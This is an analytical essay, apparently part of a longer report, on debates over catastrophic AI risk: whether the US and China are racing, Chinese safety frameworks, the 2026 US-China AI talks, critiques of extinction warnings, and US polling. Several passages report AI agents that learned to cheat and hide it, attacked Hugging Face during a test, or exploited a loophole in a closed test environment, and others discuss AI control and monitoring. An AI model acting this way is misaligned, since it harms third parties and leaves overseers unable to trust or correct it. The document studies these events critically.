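Some critics on the American left go further. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that the China threat appears to be "nothing more than a performative manipulation" that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular AI build-out. It cites the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah despite strong local opposition. He told a CNN panel that anyone who wanted China to take over American democracy should "just stop building data centers". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of a US-China arms race "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

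O'Leary's remark shows how little the argument can have to do with China. Whether residents of one county should accept a data centre depends on how much water and power it would use, how much noise it would make, and whether another site would do as well. National security might be a reason to build data centres somewhere, but it doesn't show that this one has to be in that county.

The critics are less convincing when they treat the whole threat as invented. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries can, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. No such gap existed, though Soviet missiles and the hostility between the two countries were real.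 Similarly, American firms can exploit a rivalry with China that would exist without them. But a military rivalry doesn't show that China is racing to superintelligence.

### What Beijing plans and pays for

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, and its most urgent priorities are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades and didn't let any country overpower all others within months.

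The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The promise is cautious, and it may be weaker still in Chinese, where the usual term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and could refer to a system with many ordinary uses. But the line shows that Chinese planners are at least keeping open the option of pursuing AGI.

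The state's actions also suggest that it isn't in a hurry. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need. It has also restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 instead of rushing to buy the American chips on offer. A government that expected AGI to be decisive within two years would presumably buy every good chip it could get. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" and said that China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

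That looks like a government planning for the 2030s, but there are other explanations. The Chinese government may distrust an American supplier, and Chinese companies can get computing power in other ways, such as renting it from data centres abroad. The US government moved to restrict such rentals too in November.

Chinese companies also have far less money for AGI. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

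Her explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case that China doesn't want to race. If Chinese labs spend less because they lack chips and money, their spending is little evidence of how much they want to build AGI. They might behave quite differently once Huawei's chips improve.

Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will get there, though he is still trying to build it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If many Chinese researchers agree, American predictions based on computing power alone will be a poor guide to what China does.

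### Signs that point towards a race

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

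Executives in both China and California say such things partly to attract investors and staff. But people still treat Altman's statements about superintelligence as relevant to what OpenAI is trying to do, and Wu's deserve the same weight.

The Chinese state also invests heavily in what AI developers need. In 2024 it set up the third phase of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, roughly $47 billion. The chips could eventually train a superintelligence, but they could also run factories, phones and weapons. A government with no interest in AGI would still want them, especially after the United States restricted China's supply.

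Some Chinese researchers are working on AI that improves AI, the process Amodei most wants to slow. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. A search of Chinese papers for "recursive self-improvement" might therefore miss much of it. The AI+ Initiative could be misread in the same way, since a government can fund work that leads to AGI without using the word.

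The Chinese industry is also investing much more in agents than before, and it is very competitive. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. This competition could push developers to hurry even if no official ordered a race.

By most accounts, Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, and Sacks estimates the gap at six to nine months. This small gap is often cited as the main evidence that China is racing. It shows that Chinese developers are capable and could quickly become dangerous rivals if they chose to. It is weaker evidence that they are trying to reach superintelligence first, because a company can stay close behind by copying published methods and training on a leader's outputs, but would need advances of its own to overtake.

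Chinese developers also give many of their models away. A state that believed superintelligence would soon let its owner dominate the world would have a strong reason to keep its companies' best work secret. Rendall and his co-authors do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. But Beijing could impose both later, and companies may already be withholding stronger models.

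This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want AGI and perhaps superintelligence, while the state wants the economic and military benefits of AI and is keeping AGI open as a possibility. There is no public evidence of a crash programme like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended for the United States.

### What outsiders cannot see

A secret programme would, of course, leave little public evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that China has one. They then read the published plans and find no sign of it. They think that such a programme would leave no sign in 40 per cent of cases, and that without a programme the plans would look like this 90 per cent of the time. Their estimate should fall to 31 per cent. If they think that a programme would stay hidden 80 per cent of the time, it should fall only to 47 per cent.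 (All of these figures are invented.)

Two people can therefore read the same documents and reasonably disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence, because they differ on how much it could hide. China would struggle to hide a programme that needed giant new data centres, since satellites could see them, but it could hide a small team with a better training method without much difficulty.

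Published documents also can't show what Xi Jinping privately believes about AGI, or what he would do if an American company seemed about to build it. Chinese analysts have a similar problem when they study the United States. The US government proclaims a race for global dominance, yet it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China. Rendall and his co-authors take this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing either.

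China's aims may also change in response to America's. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the worry that Americans could provoke the race they expect. A hawk can reply that China had ambitious plans for AI well before then, such as the State Council's 2017 plan, although that plan was for leadership in AI generally rather than superintelligence.

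### How Chinese officials and scientists describe the danger

Official Chinese documents treat loss of control as a real possibility. The clearest statements are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to risks and safeguards that China has published in three versions. The first, from 2024, mentioned an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more like a declaration of goals and principles.

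Version 2.0 of the framework followed in September 2025, after language models had developed into agents and small open-source models had made AI easier to obtain. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The paper notes that the framework came from China's most influential AI standards body, which makes it a better guide to official thinking than a professor's essay. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that the framework also warned of future systems that might try to escape human control.

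Version 3.0, from September 2026, brings the Chinese discussion closer to Amodei's. Thorbecke reports that it says AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend", and that whether this could exceed human control demands attention and vigilance. China also published it in English, and she thinks it was clearly aimed at Western readers, so some of its wording may be diplomacy. But the earlier versions also raise the concern about control, which makes it unlikely that officials invented it for an American audience.

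Xi has used similar language, calling on countries in 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt superintelligence, and its memo collects statements that suggest China would cooperate. The quotations are useful evidence of what Chinese leaders are willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of what they say when they disagree.

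The Chinese Communist Party censors chatbots and dislikes independent sources of power, so it also has its own reasons, apart from arguments like Eliezer Yudkowsky's, to worry about an AI system that nobody can command. That motive could make it a sincere partner in preventing loss of control, but it wouldn't reassure people who fear that the party would use obedient AI to tighten its rule.

Some of China's leading scientists have publicly warned about AI risk. In 2024, Tsinghua University professors Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined Hinton and Bengio in warning in *Science* of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In 2026, two Chinese scientists appeared with Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill when he called for international cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Superintelligence has also become an academic subject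 in China. In June, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published Yang's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

The Chinese government has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", although China's own framework contains much the same warnings. It sees the calls for slower development as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei, for example, asks for a global slowdown while trying to keep the best chips out of China, and someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude that his plan would leave China permanently behind.

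Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance.

Huawei makes AI chips and would profit from faster AI development. But Xu's reasoning is close to Amodei's view that people learn to make powerful systems safe by working on them. If developers in China and the US act on this reasoning, both will have a safety argument for going faster.

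Some evidence also suggests that Xu is too relaxed. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The American company Frontier Security says that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its closed environment during a cybersecurity test. These events are smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but they suggest that developers can encounter this type of risk before they reach the frontier.

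### The talks of 2026

Earlier in 2026, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". By September he was leading talks with China about AI safety. On 20 September, in Manhattan, he proposed that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Chip controls were not up for negotiation, and Beijing didn't say at first whether it would accept the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and presented them as part of trade consultations.

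Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and it named the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese magazine Caixin instead called them the "China-US AI dialogue" in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

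Trump's officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't show that the two governments plan to discuss machines far more capable than people.

The announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the channel could be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

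Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack shows why, because OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a hospital in Shanghai, Washington would have had nothing to pass on to Beijing during that week. Even a prompt warning helps only if the other side takes the call, and Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on an existing crisis line during the Chinese spy balloon crisis in 2023.

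Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover prevention as well. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, likewise argued in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Sharing test methods would be easier than agreeing on limits, and could show each country a little more about what the other's models can do.

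Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should start without a person. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

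Even Bessent's version is loose, because he didn't define a major operation, and a general who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds would technically be involved. Liao, the Atlantic Council researcher, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly specify which decisions people must make. That reliance would be the gradual transfer of power that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, and a rule that requires only human approval wouldn't prevent it.

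The governments then set the dialogue's next formal round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first round in September. The negotiators had to start with basic matters such as what counts as an incident.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two governments can warn each other about accidents without resolving these differences,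 but an agreement to slow down would need much more trust than they have shown so far.

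## Is the concern with catastrophe overstated, or a distraction from present harms?

People can doubt warnings of an AI catastrophe without wanting to speed AI up or beat China. Some expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Others distrust the probabilities that safety advocates quote, or think talk of extinction helps AI companies at the expense of people AI already harms. All of them accept that AI carries risks, so they disagree with safety advocates mainly about which risks governments should address and how.

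### The gap between inventing and using

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption usually takes decades, even though methods can improve within months.

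For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners did not gain much from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Generative AI showed a similar gap in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used it but it was used in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied partly on what doctors already knew.

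Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will lose control of AI, because a system has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI.

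Slow adoption gives much better protection against some dangers than others. Hospitals may take 20 years to reorganise around AI, but a terrorist group needs only one working copy. An AI developer can also use its own system for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

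Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this continues, AI will at some point surpass people without having to be all-knowing. The need for experiments would still limit how fast AI could make progress, because even a brilliant AI would have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

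### What the 2026 incidents changed

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. Their original essay had argued that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant. The concessions are large because slow adoption can't restrain a system that is dangerous before anyone has adopted it.

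They still think events support their main expectation of gradual change. The public learned of the agents' misbehavior while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* offers a hopeful precedent. In 1988 a Cornell student released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made the program overwhelm about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. The accident helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks.

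However, people mostly hear about the clumsy agents, so we can't tell from the known incidents how many agents hid their behavior better and went unnoticed. Small failures also don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, which is about systems strong enough to overpower their makers.

Kapoor and Narayanan now emphasize AI control most: restricting what agents can access and monitoring what they do, in case training has not made them trustworthy. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will require better ones. They would put additional funding into control before alignment, whereas many advocates worried about catastrophe expect control to fail against a system much smarter than its overseers.

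### Resilience or restriction

The two prefer resilience, meaning preparations that help society cope with whatever happens, to restrictions on who may have powerful AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would guard against biological weapons by checking who buys the materials. They argue that restricting the models would concentrate power in a few companies and could leave defenders without good tools.

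They admit that no compromise satisfies everyone. Wide access to open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but if it isn't, wide access could release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

Advocates can reply that resilience helps people recover, which is impossible after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Governments also have a poor record of funding resilience, so rejecting restrictions in favour of it could leave people with neither. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves show this record in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026). In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare for $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the flu pandemic of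 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed.

### What is a probability of doom worth?

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such figures with those of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could check his sums.

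In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted in 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why nobody can check Hubinger's estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws that govern its path, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which time does little to correct. If one person puts the chance of extinction this decade at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10, they give survival a 99 and a 90 per cent chance. Survival is only 1.1 times as likely on the first view, so it would be weak evidence that the first person was right.

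The spread of estimates also counts against relying on any of them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine expert forecasters in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, far above the superforecasters' figures. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want to happen.

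Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers. They do not think the forecasters intend to mislead anyone, and they support forecasting on other questions.

Advocates can accept much of this criticism, because it undermines an estimate of 0.1 per cent as well as one of 10 per cent. Officials still have to decide whether a company may train the next system. The criticism weakens calculations like those of Jones and Bostrom more than it weakens the precautionary principle, which doesn't depend on an exact figure.

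Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until they took further measurements that settled the matter. A risk that research could resolve in this way is a reason to fund the research, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want, and it may be a reason to wait for the results.

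In 1942 physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* cites this episode in asking people such as Amodei for better evidence. The request is fair, but the bomb's builders, like those of the Large Hadron Collider, had physics to reassure them, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

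Harford describes a more useful kind of forecast, from a project involving Philip Tetlock, who is known for studying forecasters. AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Smaller disasters are more common, so people can check how accurate those forecasts are and then decide how much to trust the forecasts of larger ones. The systems currently put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. These figures are much lower than Hubinger's, but even a 2 per cent chance of a billion deaths would mean 20 million deaths on average.

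### Lessons from environmentalism

In "p(Doom) Is Stupid", published by the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, who claim no expertise in computer science, apply lessons from environmental debates to AI. They advise examining each path to disaster closely, because new risks usually resemble old ones and the remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes.

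They explain the Hugging Face attack without attributing will or desire to the agents. In their account, training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. This explanation is plausible, but the outside investigators did not establish a cause. Advocates could accept all of it, since they also worry that training produces behaviour nobody intended.

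The two writers call misalignment an incoherent idea because people use the word both when a model obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys its instructions. The word is ambiguous, but this is easy to fix by stating whose intentions count. A model that designs a weapon for a terrorist does what its user wants but not what its developer wants.

They also point out that every well-known incident happened in training or testing, which they compare to test flights that push an aircraft to its limits. The comparison would work better if the agents had harmed only OpenAI, but they harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

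The Breakthrough Journal writers are more persuasive about extinction. A 2025 study by the think tank RAND concluded that nuclear war could not kill everyone because too few usable warheads exist, but that AI might do so by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to do this couldn't also build more warheads. They conclude that human extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable anyway. Many advocates could agree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, set their threshold at 100 million deaths, which such a war would exceed.

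Advocates can reject the demand for concrete paths to catastrophe by citing Rendall and colleagues' example of gorillas, who could not have foreseen how humans would defeat them. But someone could use the same reasoning to defend almost any fear. Advocates can describe the steps that would lead to an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack, and their warnings about these are the easiest to check and act on.

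The comparison with environmentalism also has a weakness. Vox's *What could actually kill us all?* (2023) reports that climate scientists broadly agree warming will not end humanity, although it may kill millions. Reporters can therefore cite them to correct exaggerated claims. AI researchers have no such agreement, and some of the leading ones are among the most alarmed. The two movements also have little contact. *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (Schliesser, 2026) suggests this is partly why people in many countries associate climate fears with the centre-left and AI fears with the libertarian right.

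### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

AI ethics critics such as Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres say that talk of extinction flatters AI companies and draws attention away from discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. A commentary in The Wire argues that warning about the future may also cost companies less than paying for the harm they do today. Véliz warned in The Irish Times against companies that sell "risk management while increasing systemic risk".

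In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai notes that when developers say "we" must align AI with what "we" want, they mean a few private companies. She thinks their alignment work mostly solves the old problem of building a product people will pay for, and leaves the companies badly prepared for the widespread suffering AI might cause.

Advocates can answer that Hinton left Google partly to warn people, and that Bengio is an academic. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave something up in the pauses of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor think the extinction warnings are wrong and harmful, but sincere. As with the bootleggers of regulatory capture, a company's motives don't determine whether its claim is true. But Dai's criticism doesn't depend on bad motives, because sincere researchers can still work on the problems their employer pays them to solve.

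The claim that concern with catastrophe distracts from present harms is a separate one, about cause and effect. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Researchers have tested whether people who hear more about extinction care less about present harms, as they should if the editors are right.

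### The distraction experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

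Each experiment randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about its immediate harms, one read about its benefits, and one read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times so that the items would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

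Reading headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how reading these headlines changed people's views of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing. A minus sign would indicate distraction. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, after allowing for the many tests the researchers ran.

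| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

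Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third experiment did not find a similar fall. Calculations from its published figures suggest that the true effect there lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. However, the experiments differed in that people rated one statement of each kind in the second and all the statements in the third.

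In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study in support of the broader claim that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry more about the others. The first experiment's results fit that claim, but the later results are too uncertain to confirm it.

Ratings also don't measure part of what the critics mean. A participant can give every danger a 9, but a legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. Reading five items once, as the participants did, is also very different from seeing years of coverage. Researchers could repeat the experiment with people who have to choose between priorities. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* shows that officials will answer surveys about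 AI.

Evidence about money and the media is harder to interpret. Gage found that AI ethics groups spent nothing on the 2026 elections, while Anthropic gave $40 million to an organisation that campaigns for binding rules on frontier AI. But Anthropic might not otherwise have given that money to research on discrimination.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that this drew far more attention than the hacking by AI agents that summer. But the hacks had received little coverage before he resigned, so his warning can't be why people ignored them.

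Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win lasting support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in a preprint that such warnings have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if talking about extinction does not distract from them.

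### What critics and advocates could both support

Kapoor and Narayanan say they agree with safety advocates on many policies that would encourage investment in control. Like Amodei, they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how companies organise their safety work. Almost everyone could support better security for agents, including those who see the Hugging Face attack as plain negligence. People who favour resilience and people who fear an engineered pandemic could both support the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

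A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, points out that the normal technology view is also compatible with laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. The two sides still disagree about bans on superintelligence and limits on open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Incident reports and independent audits should appeal to people on every side, though for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty, and they consider transparency useful whichever view of AI is right. People worried about catastrophe want outsiders to notice when AI agents escape their limits. Someone worried about discrimination could use the same audits to examine a system that rejects job applicants because of their race.

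But a law has to define an incident and specify what auditors must check. If it covers only dangers that could kill thousands of people, a biased hiring system won't be reported. The ethics critics would then be right about that law, even if talk of extinction doesn't change what the public worries about.

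## Do views on the risk follow party lines, in opinion polls and at elections?

Most Democrats and most Republicans want strict rules for AI. They differ more over how fast AI should develop, whom to trust with it, and whether to work with other countries. In November 2026 several candidates who had promised to rein in the industry won seats in Congress. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so these victories are weak evidence of how much AI mattered to voters.

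### What both parties want

Few pollsters ask directly about catastrophe. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked a nationally representative sample whether AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 56 per cent said it would (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025).

Most polls are about AI regulation and the speed of AI development rather than catastrophic risk. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults on whether they preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks or minimal regulation to promote innovation. Researchers recruited participants online without random sampling, so the results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*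 (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of development at the end of May. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC did so in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% |
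| Government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict regulation is better than minimal regulation | Rutgers University, July 2026 | 62% | 57% |
| Rules should put the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% |
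| The US should coordinate with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% |

People can give the same poll answer and mean different things. Someone who says AI threatens the future of humanity may be thinking of extinction, or of a lonelier world with fewer jobs. "Strict regulation" could mean a ban on superintelligence or a warning label on chatbots. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for regulation once they accounted for age, income, ideology and other traits. Because ideology overlaps heavily with party, this doesn't show that liberals and conservatives agree.

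Age can matter more than party. In the Fox poll, 88 per cent of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest before innovation, against 66 per cent of those under 30. That is a gap of 22 points, compared with six between Democrats and Republicans. Yet young people are not fonder of AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47 per cent of adults under 30 said it does more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier.

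The two polls on the speed of AI development differ widely on Republicans' views. Between the two polls, Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it. Voters often take their views from leaders they trust, so some Republicans may have changed their minds. But the pollsters used different wording and methods, which could explain part of the gap. The share of all adults who thought AI was advancing too quickly was nearly the same in both polls, at 63 per cent in the Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*) and 64 per cent in AP-NORC's October poll.

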